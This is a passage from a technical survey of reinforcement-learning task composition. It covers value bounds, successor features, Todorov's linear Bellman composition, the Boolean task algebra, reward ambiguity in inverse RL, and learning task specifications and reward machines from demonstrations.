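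However, a low regret doesn't mean that the agent does what anyone wanted. In the corridor with the parcel, the state-by-state minimum of the two rewards is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal for it and has zero regret. If the robot acts on the minimum of the two Q-functions with a discount factor of 0.9, it goes right from cell 2 (0.9 against 0.73) and left from cell 3 (0.81 against 0). It therefore moves back and forth between these two cells forever, and never fetches the parcel or docks.

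The bounds are more useful for speeding up training on a composite reward. Adamczyk and colleagues trained a Q-network on an "or" task in a 6-by-6 grid and penalised it whenever its values fell below the lower bound. In 50 trials, the penalty removed the violations faster than the other variants did. Applying the bound only at test time also produced high scores, but the network's Q-values stayed inaccurate. Either old policy already solves an "or" task, so a high score did not prove that the network had learned the new one.

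Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023), in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds*, derive upper and lower bounds on the true value from any guess. They apply the Bellman equation to the guess once, find the largest and smallest changes over all states and actions, and multiply these by γ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.99, a largest change of 0.1 allows the true value to be up to 9.9 above the updated estimate. In large worlds, they take the extremes over a batch of stored moves instead of all states, so the bounds are no longer guaranteed.

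### Work since 2025

Recent work on combining Q-functions and policies has mostly developed the pessimistic approach. Storing enough policies makes GPI optimal for every weighted sum, but the number needed often grows exponentially with the number of rewards. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number by adding a second policy that chooses new weights for GPI in each state. The agent can therefore pursue one reward in some states and another elsewhere, even if the task's weights never change.

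The algorithm starts with a single stored policy, trains the policy that chooses the weights, and looks for sums that the agent still can't solve optimally. It then trains a new policy for one of these sums and repeats the process until none are left. Alegre and colleagues prove that the result is optimal for every weighted sum, and they report that its lead over other GPI methods grows with the number of rewards. But the method requires a good deal of training before it saves any. A natural first policy is the one for equal weights, which in the tricky pair means training directly on the composite task.

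*Robust Successor Features* (2026) bounds GPI's loss by the distance between the old and new weights, the distance between the old and new dynamics, and two prediction-error terms. This limits a robot's loss on a slightly wetter floor if the reward is still correct there. It can't correct a learned reward that fits the demonstrations on a dry floor but is wrong on a wet one.

Successor features also need a list of rewards or features to add up. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) notes that the method can be exact only for rewards that are weighted sums of these features, which generally excludes a minimum or a maximum. Designers usually write the features by hand. In *Composing Task Knowledge with Modular Successor Feature Approximators*, Carvalho, Filos and colleagues (2023) trained agents to pick up one type of object at a time, then tested them on picking up several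 types while avoiding others. A standard network did much worse when it had to learn the features itself, but a modular network learned features that worked about as well as the hand-written ones.

The optimistic approach remains exact when there are no later choices. *Lever* (2026) adds Q-functions directly only when the discount factor is zero, which means future rewards don't count. For other discount factors, it says that solving the Bellman equation for the composite task is impractical at scale when the agent can't collect new experience. Divergence correction tries to do this computation in advance, for all weights at once.

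### An exact answer for the wrong weights

With two tasks, exact Q-functions and an exact correction, the robot gets the optimal policy for any weighted average without further training. But someone has to supply the weights and the scale of each reward. Suppose the teacher of the second task has the same trouble with the joystick as Ben, so IRL learns rewards for that task that are a quarter of their true size. In the two-branch example, the shared branch is then worth 3.75 in the learned composite task, and the contested branch 5.02.

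The corrected robot takes the contested branch 78 percent of the time and almost always turns left at the fork. With the true rewards, it would take that branch only 42 percent of the time and turn left and right equally often. Even though the correction has worked perfectly, the robot achieves nothing on the second task in about three runs out of four.

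## Exact composition when tasks differ only in their goals

Divergence correction is exact, but the robot has to learn the correction. For some families of tasks, the robot can get the exact answer by combining the old solutions, with no further learning. The tasks in such a family share the same world and the same reward for every ordinary move, and differ only in the reward each goal state gives.

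### A linear Bellman equation

In Emanuel Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2007), the agent sets the probabilities of the next state directly instead of picking an action. Without any control, the world would move from s to s′ with probability p(s′|s). If the agent chooses different probabilities u(s′|s), it incurs a penalty equal to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(u/p) under u. The penalty is zero if the agent changes nothing.

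If r(s) is the reward of state s, the optimal value is

V(s) = r(s) + log Σ p(s′|s) · exp(V(s′))

where the sum runs over all next states. This is again a soft maximum. Writing z(s) for exp(V(s)) turns it into

z(s) = exp(r(s)) · Σ p(s′|s) · z(s′)

The equation is now linear because each state's z is a weighted sum of its neighbours' z. The best policy moves from s to s′ with probability proportional to p(s′|s) · z(s′).

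Suppose the three-cell corridor has a kitchen in place of the wall at its left end, so that both ends are goals. Each move has a reward of −1, and without control the robot drifts left or right with equal probability. Solving the three equations gives, for cell 1,

z = 0.191 · exp(reward for the kitchen) + 0.007 · exp(reward for the dock)

The two coefficients depend only on the map and the reward per move. Changing the goal rewards changes the two exponentials and nothing else.

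This is why solutions add up. Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009), considers several tasks with the same dynamics, the same goal states and the same rewards everywhere except at the goals. If z₁ and z₂ solve two of them, then w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ solves the task whose reward at each goal g is

r(g) = log(w₁ · exp(r₁(g)) + w₂ · exp(r₂(g)))

With equal weights of ½, this reward is never above the larger of the two original rewards and at most log 2 (about 0.69) below it. The composite task is therefore a soft "or", in which a goal is good if it is good in either task.

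The composite policy is a mixture of the two old policies, and task 1's share of it in state s is

w₁z₁(s) / (w₁z₁(s) + w₂z₂(s))

The share changes from state to state, so the robot mostly follows whichever task is worth more from its current state. Todorov tested this on a model of a human arm with about 20 million states. He mixed the controllers for two targets, and the hand went to one or the other depending on where it started. It could also switch targets if something pushed it on the way.

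### A constant that changes the mixture

Suppose task 1 has a value of 2 in some state and task 2 has a value of 0. With equal weights, task 1's share is e² / (e² + e⁰), or 88 percent.

Adding 3 to all of task 2's goal rewards doesn't change task 2's own policy, because every episode ends at exactly one goal and so every trajectory gains the same 3. (This is potential shaping with the same potential in every non-goal state.) But the value of task 2 rises from 0 to 3, so task 1's share falls to e² / (e² + e³), or 27 percent. The robot now mostly does task 2, although neither task's demonstrations would change.

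Todorov notices a version of this in a class of problems with quadratic costs. Each solution contains a constant that doesn't affect that solution's controller, so engineers rarely compute it, but it does affect the mixture.

The same constant is missing from Todorov's method for inferring goals. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) presents composition right after a form of IRL that estimates state values from observed moves by minimising a convex function. Adding the same number to all the values leaves this function unchanged, because each move adds the number once for the state it enters and subtracts it once for the state it leaves. The data therefore can't determine the number, and if someone learned two tasks this way and then mixed them, each task's share would depend on an arbitrary choice. Todorov doesn't discuss using the two methods together.

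### What the linear equation requires

Todorov reports that the equation is linear for every standard way of adding up rewards except discounting. With a discount factor, z(s′) must be raised to the power γ, so a sum of solutions is no longer a solution. This rules out exact composition for the learned reward in the lava gridworld, which came with a discount factor of 0.69.

The agent must also be able to change the probability of any random outcome. Suppose a robot on a wet floor slips into lava 20 percent of the time. In Todorov's model, it can rule out the slip by accepting a penalty of log(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22, but a real robot can't prevent slipping this way. Todorov considers this requirement one of the model's more significant limitations because it excludes disturbances that the controls couldn't produce.

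### From control theory to a video game

Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, carry the result over to agents that choose ordinary actions. They assume that the world is deterministic, that there is no discounting, and that the tasks' rewards differ only at the goals. The agent is soft-optimal with temperature α. In this setting, the composite Q-function is exactly

Q(s,a) = α log Σ wₖ · exp(Qₖ(s,a) / α)

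with weights that add up to 1. The proof is the same as Todorov's. Without chance events, exp(Q/α) obeys a linear equation, and if the formula holds at the goals it holds everywhere.

A weight wₖ has the same effect as adding α log wₖ to all of task k's goal rewards. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the favoured task an advantage of log 9, or 2.2 units of reward, at a temperature of 1, but only 0.22 at a temperature of 0.1. As the temperature falls to zero, the weights lose their effect and the formula reduces to the larger of the Q-values. Van Niekerk and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because an agent can blend tasks smoothly only if it behaves somewhat randomly. Lowering the temperature doesn't shrink the effect of an arbitrary constant in the rewards. If the value of task 2 is 3 because of the added constant and the value of task 1 is 2, an agent without randomness always does task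 2.

A test of the formula used a small video game with six objects: squares and circles in blue, beige and purple. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, and picking up the right object gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Neural networks learned each task separately, using images of the screen. Taking the larger of the Q-values for "purple" and "blue" produced an agent that went to the nearest object of either colour, with no further training.

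Van Niekerk and colleagues found this easier than training directly on the combined task. In direct training, the agent became erratic if the temperature was too high and forgot some of the objects if it was too low. They had no exact rule for "and", so for "blue and square" they averaged the Q-functions. The agent then behaved sensibly but not optimally, especially near the beige square.

### How Q-functions lose the common goal

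Computing an exact "and" requires information that ordinary Q-functions don't contain. Suppose a robot stands at a junction of three hallways. A charger is one move to the left, and the kitchen is one move to the right. A pantry that has its own charger and adjoins the kitchen is five moves straight ahead. Task 1 is to park at a charger and task 2 is to park by the kitchen, so only the pantry suits both. Parking ends the episode and gives a reward of 2 if the place suits the task and 0 if it doesn't. Each move gives a reward of −0.1.

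At the junction, going straight ahead has a Q-value of 1.7 for both tasks. An agent with only one of the tasks would get this value by turning round after one move to go to its nearest goal and stay there, not by going to the pantry. Turning left has a Q-value of 1.9 for task 1 and −0.1 for task 2, and turning right has the reverse. The minimum of the two Q-functions is therefore highest for going straight ahead.

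One move further on, turning back has a Q-value of 1.8 for both tasks and going on has 1.6. If the robot follows the minimum of the Q-functions, it goes back to the junction, turns round again, and never parks. Averaging the Q-functions leads to the same loop.

The cause, according to *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020), is that an ordinary value function records only how well the agent can do with its best goal, usually the nearest one. If the goal that two tasks share is further away, neither task's value function contains information about it.

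Nangue Tasse and colleagues index the Q-function by goal. Q(s,g,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then ending the episode at goal g, even if g is a bad goal for the task. To learn it, the agent receives a huge penalty whenever it ends up at a goal other than g. The penalty must be at least the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, multiplied by the number of steps needed to cross the map. In practice, they say, one can use the lowest number the computer can represent. The agent can recover the ordinary Q-function at any time by taking the maximum over goals.

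### "And", "or" and "not"

Nangue Tasse and colleagues make the same assumptions as van Niekerk and colleagues about the world and the rewards, but their agent always takes the best action. They define three operations on the rewards:

- "And" is the minimum of the two rewards.
- "Or" is the maximum.
- "Not" is a reflection, which adds the highest and the lowest reward that any task gives for the goal, and subtracts the task's own reward. With rewards of 2 and 0, it turns a 2 into a 0 and a 0 into a 2.

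Applying the same operations to the goal-indexed Q-functions gives exactly the goal-indexed Q-function of the composite task. The proof is short. The best route to the pantry is the same whatever the task, since the tasks differ only in what happens on arrival. The value of heading for the pantry is therefore a route cost G, shared by all tasks, plus the task's reward for parking there, and

min(G + r₁, G + r₂) = G + min(r₁, r₂)

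The same step works for the maximum and the reflection. In the example, the values at the junction are as follows.

| Goal | Task 1 (charger) | Task 2 (kitchen) | 1 and 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 but not 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger | 1.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Kitchen | −0.1 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Pantry | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The robot heads for the goal with the highest value. For "1 and 2" this is the pantry. After the first move, the pantry's value rises to 1.6 and the other two fall to −0.2, so the robot keeps heading for the pantry and no longer loops.

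The exact result holds for any goal rewards. If there are only two reward levels, the operations also obey all the laws of a Boolean algebra, the rules that "and", "or" and "not" follow in logic. With three levels, some of these laws fail. For example, if a goal has a reward of 1 under task 1, on a scale from 0 to 2, its reward under "not task 1" is the reflection, which is also 1. The goal's reward under "task 1 and not task 1" is then 1, when it should be 0 because no goal can satisfy a contradiction.

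### Four rooms and six objects

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the method on a grid with four connected rooms and a goal in the centre of each. Each move gave a reward of −0.1, and reaching a correct goal gave a reward of 2. The agent learned two base tasks, reaching either of the top rooms and reaching either of the left rooms. By combining these with "and", "or" and "not", it could solve all 16 tasks that can be built this way, including "top or left but not both". It could reach the bottom right room, which neither base task rewards, because it had learned a route to every goal.

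With only "or", two base tasks give three tasks instead of 16. The gap grows quickly with the number of goals. Each goal only needs a different pattern of good and bad across the base tasks, so six base tasks are enough for 40 goals (a caption in the paper gives seven). Those six cover all 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible sets of good goals, whereas "or" alone would require 40 base tasks.

Learning is slower at the start because a goal-indexed Q-function takes more experience to learn than an ordinary one. In the four rooms, the difference was only a constant factor. The agent learns faster by using every move to update its estimates for all the goals it has found so far, whichever one it was heading for.

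In the video game with the six objects, the agent learned "blue" and "square" from images and then combined them. For "and", which van Niekerk and colleagues had only approximated, it collected the blue square. It also handled "blue or square but not both". The neural networks make small errors, so the proof does not guarantee an optimal policy here, but Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that the composed agents acted optimally.

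They also tested composition when their assumptions didn't hold. In the four rooms, they added rewards for being near a goal, let the tasks end at different places, and made the agent sometimes slip in a random direction. The composed policies remained optimal or close to it for most of the 16 tasks.

This is encouraging, but the test was mild. The added rewards can't exceed 0.1 per step, against 2 for reaching a goal, so at most they cancel the cost of moving. Two learned rewards may differ much more than this on the steps before the goal. The evaluation also used the original rewards instead of the modified ones. The experiment shows that the agents still reached the right rooms.

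### Minimum or average

Nangue Tasse and colleagues criticise the earlier practice of treating "and" as an average of rewards. If one task is to reach the left side of a plane and the other to reach the bottom, the average also rewards places on the left but not at the bottom. Hunt and colleagues' correction doesn't help with this, because it makes the agent optimal for the average.

At the junction, parking at the nearby charger earns 1 under the average, or 0.9 after subtracting 0.1 for the move. Reaching the pantry earns 2 minus 0.1 per move, so a perfect planner goes there only if it is fewer than 11 moves away. Otherwise the planner parks at the charger and leaves task 2 undone.

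Under the minimum, the charger is worth −0.1, and the robot goes to the pantry if it is fewer than 21 moves away. Otherwise, it stops at the nearest unsuitable place to avoid further move penalties. So the minimum doesn't guarantee that the robot does both tasks either. The minimum does so reliably only if the reward gap between good and bad goals is larger than the total move penalty for any trip. With a gap twice that size, the average would work here too.

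The criticism grows stronger with more tasks. With ten tasks, a place that suits nine of them has an average reward of 1.8, only 0.2 less than a place that suits all ten, so the robot would choose it to save three moves. The minimum gives a reward of 0 to a place that fails even one task, however many tasks there are.

### More than a strict "and" or "or"

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues objected that composition by soft optimality offers only a strict "and" or a strict "or". Nangue Tasse and colleagues also say that earlier work on logical composition covered only these two operations. The objection no longer holds for tasks of this kind, because the 2020 algebra includes negation, and therefore conditionals such as "if A then B" ("not A, or B"). The "or" was also less strict than the objection suggests, since Todorov's version already had weights.

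All of this applies only to where the robot ends up, whereas Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define their operations over whole trajectories. "Dock and not parcel" stops the robot from ending its trip at the parcel, but the robot may still drive over it on the way. Lava is easier to handle if touching it ends the episode, because each lava tile is then one of the goals, and the huge penalty for ending at the wrong goal keeps the robot's routes away from it.

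The task "dry off before recharging" still needs a state that records whether the robot is wet. "Recharge while dry" and "recharge while wet" are then two different goals, and the algebra can require the first and exclude the second.

In one experiment, Van Niekerk and colleagues combined the Q-functions for "blue", "beige" and "purple" with the maximum and let the game continue after each pick-up instead of ending at the first. The agent collected all the objects, always taking whichever looked best next. This can be inefficient. If a robot on a line has objects 1 step to its right, 5 steps to its right and 2 steps to its left, collecting them by always going to the nearest takes 11 steps, while starting with the one on the left takes 9. The maximum also can't express a required order, such as blue before beige, because it contains no record of what the agent has already collected.

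### Applying the algebra to learned rewards

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* describes the requirement that tasks differ only at their goals as a strong restriction. Designers who write the rewards themselves can easily meet it. Standard IRL does not ensure that the learned rewards meet it, even if the teachers' true rewards do.

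Suppose Ana teaches the robot to park at a charger and Ben teaches it to park by the kitchen. If IRL returns Ana's reward with an arbitrary constant of 3 added at every goal, the minimum of the two rewards reduces to Ben's task alone, as in the earlier parking example, and the robot parks by the kitchen. This is the exact optimum for the minimum of the two learned rewards, so no theorem has failed. But a good goal is worth 5 in Ana's reward and 2 in Ben's, so maximizing the minimum no longer means satisfying both tasks.

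If the learned rewards also differ in cells other than the goals, the theorem no longer applies. Suppose IRL returns Ana's true reward plus a shaping term that affects only the cell just past the junction. Entering this cell gives 3 less reward, and leaving it gives 3 more. Ana's best behaviour doesn't change. But all her goal-indexed values in this cell are 3 higher, so the minimum again comes from Ben's task, which favours turning back to the kitchen. At the junction nothing has changed, and the pantry is still best. The robot therefore drives back and forth between the two cells forever, which is the failure that indexing by goal had fixed.

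Adamczyk and colleagues' bounds still hold when the assumptions about goals and chance both fail.

A wrong temperature does less harm here than it did to the sum. Even if Ben's learned rewards shrink to a quarter of their size, the pantry still has the highest minimum at the junction.

The better approach is to restrict the IRL method to rewards that fit the assumptions, so that every move has the same reward and only the goals differ. If the robot can undo its moves, the only shaping still possible is adding the same constant at every goal, because a shaping term that raises the reward for a move lowers the reward for the reverse move.

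We can then also recover the scale from the penalty for a move, as we did from a minute's delay for Ana and Ben, provided that both teachers dislike a move equally.

The remaining constant disappears if there are only two reward levels, since the designer can set the reward to 2 for good goals and 0 for bad goals in every task. The learner then only has to infer from each teacher which goals are good.

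Even this requires the right demonstrations. From the junction, a skilled Ana always parks at the nearby charger, so her behaviour doesn't show whether the pantry would also suit her. Someone would have to start her close to the pantry and see whether she parks there or drives away. Demonstrations can omit information about the common goal, as ordinary Q-functions do, and no way of combining the results can recover it.

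## Learning Boolean task specifications instead of rewards

The Boolean task algebra covers only where a robot ends up, so it cannot express a rule such as "dry off before recharging", which concerns the whole trajectory. For rules like this, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues propose learning a set of acceptable trajectories, called a task specification, instead of a reward. Combining tasks by "and", "or" and "triggers", as defined earlier, then means taking intersections, unions and complements of these sets.

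A set has no scale and no additive constant, so the two ambiguities that caused problems for Ana and Ben disappear. Programmers usually code success as 1 and failure as 0, but Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out that almost any other two numbers would lead to the same inferences. Ben's trouble with the joystick also matters less. It makes him fail more often, so his rule is harder to identify, but the robot gives the rule full weight once it has identified it.

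### Scoring a specification

The robot needs a way to tell how well each candidate set explains the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrator meets a specification with probability p, and an agent that picks its actions at random meets it with probability q. The principle of maximum entropy then gives a trajectory τ the probability

P(τ) = P_random(τ) · p/q if τ meets the specification

P(τ) = P_random(τ) · (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't

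where P_random(τ) is the probability that random actions produce τ. The reason is that maximum entropy multiplies each trajectory's weight by the exponential of its reward, and the reward here takes only two values. All acceptable trajectories therefore get the same multiplier, and so do all unacceptable ones. Only the two multipliers above make the acceptable trajectories add up to p and the others to 1 − p.

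Now suppose that k out of n demonstrations meet the specification. Taking logarithms and dropping P_random, which is the same for every candidate, leaves

score = k log(p/q) + (n − k) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Because p is unknown, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues estimate it as k/n. The score is then n times the KL divergence between a coin with probability p of heads and one with probability q. It is high when the demonstrator meets the specification far more often than random actions do.

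For example, suppose five demonstrations all meet two specifications, and random actions meet the first 1 percent of the time and the second 20 percent of the time. The scores are 5 log(1/0.01) ≈ 23.0 and 5 log(1/0.2) ≈ 8.0. If both specifications were equally likely beforehand, the stricter one is now 20⁵, or 3.2 million, times as likely as the other. It would still score higher, at 15.9, if one of the five demonstrations violated it.

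The formula gives "never touch lava" and "touch lava at some point" the same score, because a demonstrator who always satisfies one never satisfies the other. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues break the tie by assuming that the demonstrator does at least as well as random actions would. Armstrong and Mindermann would count this as a normative assumption, though it is a very mild one.

A more serious problem is that among sets that contain all the demonstrations, the smallest always scores highest. With five different demonstrations of ten steps each, four possible actions per step and no chance events, the set containing only those five trajectories has a q of about 5 in a million and a score of 61. A robot that could choose any set would therefore conclude that the task is to copy one of the demonstrations exactly.

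The same bias also favors rules that include coincidences in the demonstrations. Suppose all five demonstrations happen to avoid some corner, and half of the random trajectories that meet the true rule avoid it too. Adding "and avoid that corner" then raises the score by 5 log 2 ≈ 3.5. The only protection is to restrict the candidate rules in advance, so the result depends as much on the list of candidates as on the formula.

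### Searching 930 candidates

In the lava gridworld, the programmers gave the robot the rule "recharge and avoid lava" and a small grammar for generating candidates for the missing rule. The grammar combines the four tile colours with the words "not", "and" and "if" and with expressions about the past such as "at least once" and "since". It produces 930 candidates, including odd ones such as "get wet before entering lava".

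A computer can quickly check how many of the five demonstrations satisfy a candidate specification. Finding q is much slower because it requires counting the random action sequences that satisfy the candidate, which took 0.4 seconds on average even in this small world.

The search avoids most of this counting by using inclusion. If every trajectory that meets A also meets B, random actions can't meet A more often than B. When the same demonstrations meet both, A scores at least as high, so the algorithm can skip computing q for B. It arranges the candidates in a graph from stricter to looser, starting at the specification that no trajectory meets. As it moves through the graph, it computes q for a candidate only if the candidate is met by more demonstrations than any of its immediate stricter neighbours.

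The search needed 172 of these computations instead of 930 and took about 95 seconds. It selected the rule that whenever the robot touches a blue tile, it must touch a brown one before it next touches a yellow one, which means "dry off before recharging".

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues then combined this rule with the lava rule and confirmed that the robot can satisfy both. The combined specification also works on the map with one fewer charger, where the learned reward had sent the robot through lava. The shortcut through lava is outside the set of allowed paths, so its value is zero no matter how much time it saves.

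However, every candidate in the search already included the lava rule. The robot only had to find the candidate that best completed a task it mostly knew, which is easier than learning two rules separately and then intersecting them.

### Demonstrators who slip

The 2017 score depends only on whether each demonstration succeeded. A failure multiplies the likelihood by (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is less than 1 whenever p is larger than q. A failed demonstration therefore counts against the true task, even if the demonstrator was clearly attempting it.

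Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested this with a single failed demonstration, in which an agent heads for a yellow tile but wind pushes it off course. In the 2017 model, the true task scores lower than the hypothesis that the agent has no task. Their replacement uses maximum causal entropy, which evaluates each action based on what the agent knew when it acted. With this method, the true task is rated more than three times as likely as any alternative they tried.

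The new model takes much more computation because it applies the soft Bellman equations to whole histories, and the number of histories grows exponentially with episode length.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compress the tree of possible histories into a binary decision diagram, a graph that merges branches with identical futures and skips choices that can't affect the result. For instance, once the robot has touched lava, the task has failed whatever it does next, so a single "failed" node replaces the rest of that branch. The soft value must still include the entropy of the skipped choices, which adds log 4 per skipped move. The diagram grows only linearly with episode length, as long as a small automaton can check the rule.

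Diagrams are also practical to combine. The diagram for "avoid lava" has 1,797 nodes and the one for "recharge" has 1,628. Their intersection has 523 nodes, compared with a possible maximum of 2.9 million, and adding the drying rule brings it to 577.

Their main experiment used six demonstrations of the three-part task. One fails because the agent keeps slipping and runs out of time to dry off. The table gives the log-likelihood of each candidate relative to having no task.

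| Candidate | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| No task | 0 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The true task scores highest, by a factor of about 160,000. But two of its three parts, the lava rule and the drying rule, each score lower alone than no task. An agent whose only task was to avoid lava would presumably have stayed well away from it instead of driving past it to a charger. A robot that tested each rule separately on these demonstrations would reject both of these rules and have nothing left to intersect with "recharge". Although intersecting two known sets is simple, the robot may have to learn them together.

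This might matter less if a teacher demonstrated each rule separately. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia also tested only eight candidates, which they picked by hand. They leave open how a robot should choose candidates and how to set the prior probabilities that would stop it from overfitting.

### Automata from one or two demonstrations

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues address both questions in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*. Their candidate specifications are deterministic finite automata, machines with a finite number of memory states that read the tile colours one at a time and end in either an accepting or a rejecting state. There are infinitely many such automata, so the robot can't list them all.

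The search minimises the length of the automaton's description plus the surprise of the demonstrations, which is minus the logarithm of their probability. The length penalty discourages memorising, since an automaton that accepts only a few long trajectories needs many states. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Pick a small automaton that agrees with a list of trajectories labelled "success" or "failure". The list starts empty.
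2. Compute the soft-optimal policy for this automaton and find where the demonstrations are surprising.
3. Take a trajectory that departs from a demonstration at that point, and switch its label in the direction that makes the demonstration less surprising.
4. Add it to the list and repeat, sometimes keeping a worse automaton and returning every ten rounds to one of the best so far.

For example, suppose a robot slips into the water, visits a brown tile and then heads for a charger. The detour would be surprising if its task were only to recharge and avoid lava, so the algorithm labels the direct route to the charger a failure. One of the smallest automata that reject the direct route but accept the detour contains the drying rule.

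When the search was given the lava and recharging rules, it found a likely automaton from one unfinished demonstration in fewer than six rounds. From two complete demonstrations, it also learned that touching lava ruins the task permanently. Listing automata in order of size did much worse for the same number of rounds. These are good results for so little data, though the world was an 8-by-8 grid and the runs took six to nine minutes.

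The learned automata differ from the true one in how they treat trajectories that continue after the robot has recharged. The demonstrations effectively end there, so many of these automata explain them equally well. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of demonstrations. For example, demonstrations on a map without lava can't teach the robot to avoid lava.

This ambiguity causes problems only when someone combines the tasks. Suppose a second rule requires the robot to deliver a parcel after recharging. One learned automaton may forbid lava on the delivery trip while another allows it, even though both fit the demonstrations. Specifications therefore don't fully meet the requirement that equally good explanations should lead to the same combined behaviour. They remove the ambiguity about scale, but the robot may still have to guess which specification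 the teacher intended.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton that gives a numerical reward at each step instead of a single accept-or-reject result at the end. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) gives an example that tracks the agent's progress in visiting a red triangle, a green object and a blue object in that order, and gives a reward of 1 at the end.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows how to infer a reward machine from behaviour alone. If an agent acts differently in the same cell after two histories, those histories must lead to different states of the machine. Each such pair of histories becomes a logical constraint, and a solver finds the smallest machine that satisfies all of them. Ordinary IRL then supplies the rewards.

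Shehab and colleagues prove that histories up to a certain length are enough to find a machine that produces the same behaviour as the true one. That length is the number of cells times the square of the largest number of memory states allowed. For a task of patrolling four rooms on a 4-by-4 grid, this is 16 × 4² = 256 steps, but six steps were enough in practice.

In another example, a robot must stack blocks in two arrangements while avoiding a third. Once it has succeeded or failed, its actions no longer affect its reward, so it acts at random. More than 1,000 machines with four memory states fit this behaviour, because the data don't distinguish success from failure. The ambiguity is harmless for imitation, but such a machine would be of little use in a composite task like "stack the blocks, then recharge", where the robot must detect whether it has finished stacking.

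Reward machines solve the memory problem but not the scale problem. As Shehab and colleagues note, a machine with only one memory state leaves the same ambiguity as standard IRL, so adding two learned machines still requires an exchange rate between their rewards. No exchange rate is needed if the reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, as *FORM* (2025) assumes, but then the machine is a specification again. *FORM* also notes that learning a reward machine quickly becomes infeasible as the number of memory states or observable events grows.

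All of these methods need someone to label which cells are lava, water or chargers. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this requirement by inferring the labels together with the reward machine. On the patrol task, the algorithm recovered the machine and the grouping of cells into rooms, except for the names of the rooms and memory states.

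Doing this exhaustively took 414 million pairs of histories and about 25 gigabytes of memory. A faster version looks for pairs on which half of a sample of the remaining candidates disagree, so each answer can rule out many candidates. It needed 292,000 pairs and cut the running time from two hours to one.

The algorithm assumes that the robot can look up the agent's exact action probabilities after any history, which is far more information than a few demonstrations provide. Shehab and colleagues call the work a foundational step rather than a practical solution. The learned labels also apply only to particular cells, so they can't be used to identify lava on a different map. The drying rule carried over to new maps because it referred to colours that the programmers had supplied.

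### Templates and languages for tasks

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) restricts the candidate specifications to a template with three kinds of clause: conditions that must always hold, subtasks the robot must eventually complete, and pairs of subtasks with a fixed order. The method returns a probability distribution over combinations of these clauses instead of a single best rule.

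Its likelihood doesn't require a model of the world. A specification with N clauses has 2^N possible patterns of met and unmet clauses, and Shah and colleagues treat them all as equally likely without other information. For successful demonstrations, this gives the 2017 score with q set to 1/2^N. Five successes then add 3.5 to the score for every clause, however easy the clause is to meet.

Suppose the only lava tile is in a far corner, and random actions avoid it 99 percent of the time. Five demonstrations that avoid it contribute 0.05 under the 2017 score and 3.5 under the clause-counting score. Counting clauses takes much less computation, but it is even more likely to mistake accidental behavior for intended behavior. Shah and colleagues still report more than 90 percent similarity between inferred and true specifications, in synthetic tests and in setting a real dinner table. The designers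 supplied the list of possible clauses for these tasks, which probably removed many of the accidental ones.

A user who knows the rules can also write them in SPECTRL, a language that Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2019) present in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. It has four constructions: achieve a condition, do a task while ensuring a condition, do one task after another, and do one task or another. A compiler turns the specification into a reward function and adds the memory that the task needs. In their benchmark, the resulting policies succeeded at least 97 percent of the time on every task. The language has no "not" for whole tasks and no general "and", though a user can write "A then B, or B then A".

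Rewards of 0 and 1 make learning slow, because a robot that almost succeeds gets no more credit than one that never moves. Jothimurugan and colleagues therefore score how well a trajectory meets each condition. For example, the score for "avoid the obstacle" is the distance to the obstacle, and the score for "keep some fuel" is the amount of fuel left. When conditions are joined by "and", the combined score is the minimum of their scores, and when they are joined by "or", it is the maximum.

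The minimum of two learned rewards depended on arbitrary constants, but here zero always marks the border between success and failure, so a positive minimum means the robot meets every condition. Units still affect the size of the minimum. If the robot is half a metre from the obstacle and has 0.2 litres of fuel, the minimum is 0.2, but measuring the fuel in millilitres changes it to 0.5.

When outcomes are random, an agent that maximizes its average degree can also choose a less reliable policy. Suppose one policy always succeeds with a degree of 0.1, and another has a degree of 1 in 60 percent of runs and −0.1 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.56, but fails 40 percent of the time. Jothimurugan and colleagues' guarantee that their shaped rewards preserve the optimal policy covers only deterministic worlds. For random ones, they rely on experiments.

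### What a yes-or-no task leaves out

A Boolean specification can't express a trade-off, such as fetching the parcel only if it is worth the delay. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that it also can't express "run as fast as possible", but they suggest "win the race" as a substitute. If the runner might lose at any moment, the best way to win is to run fast. This substitute works when the task has such a risk, but many tasks don't. Without a time limit, a safe route of 800 steps satisfies the specification as well as one of eight.

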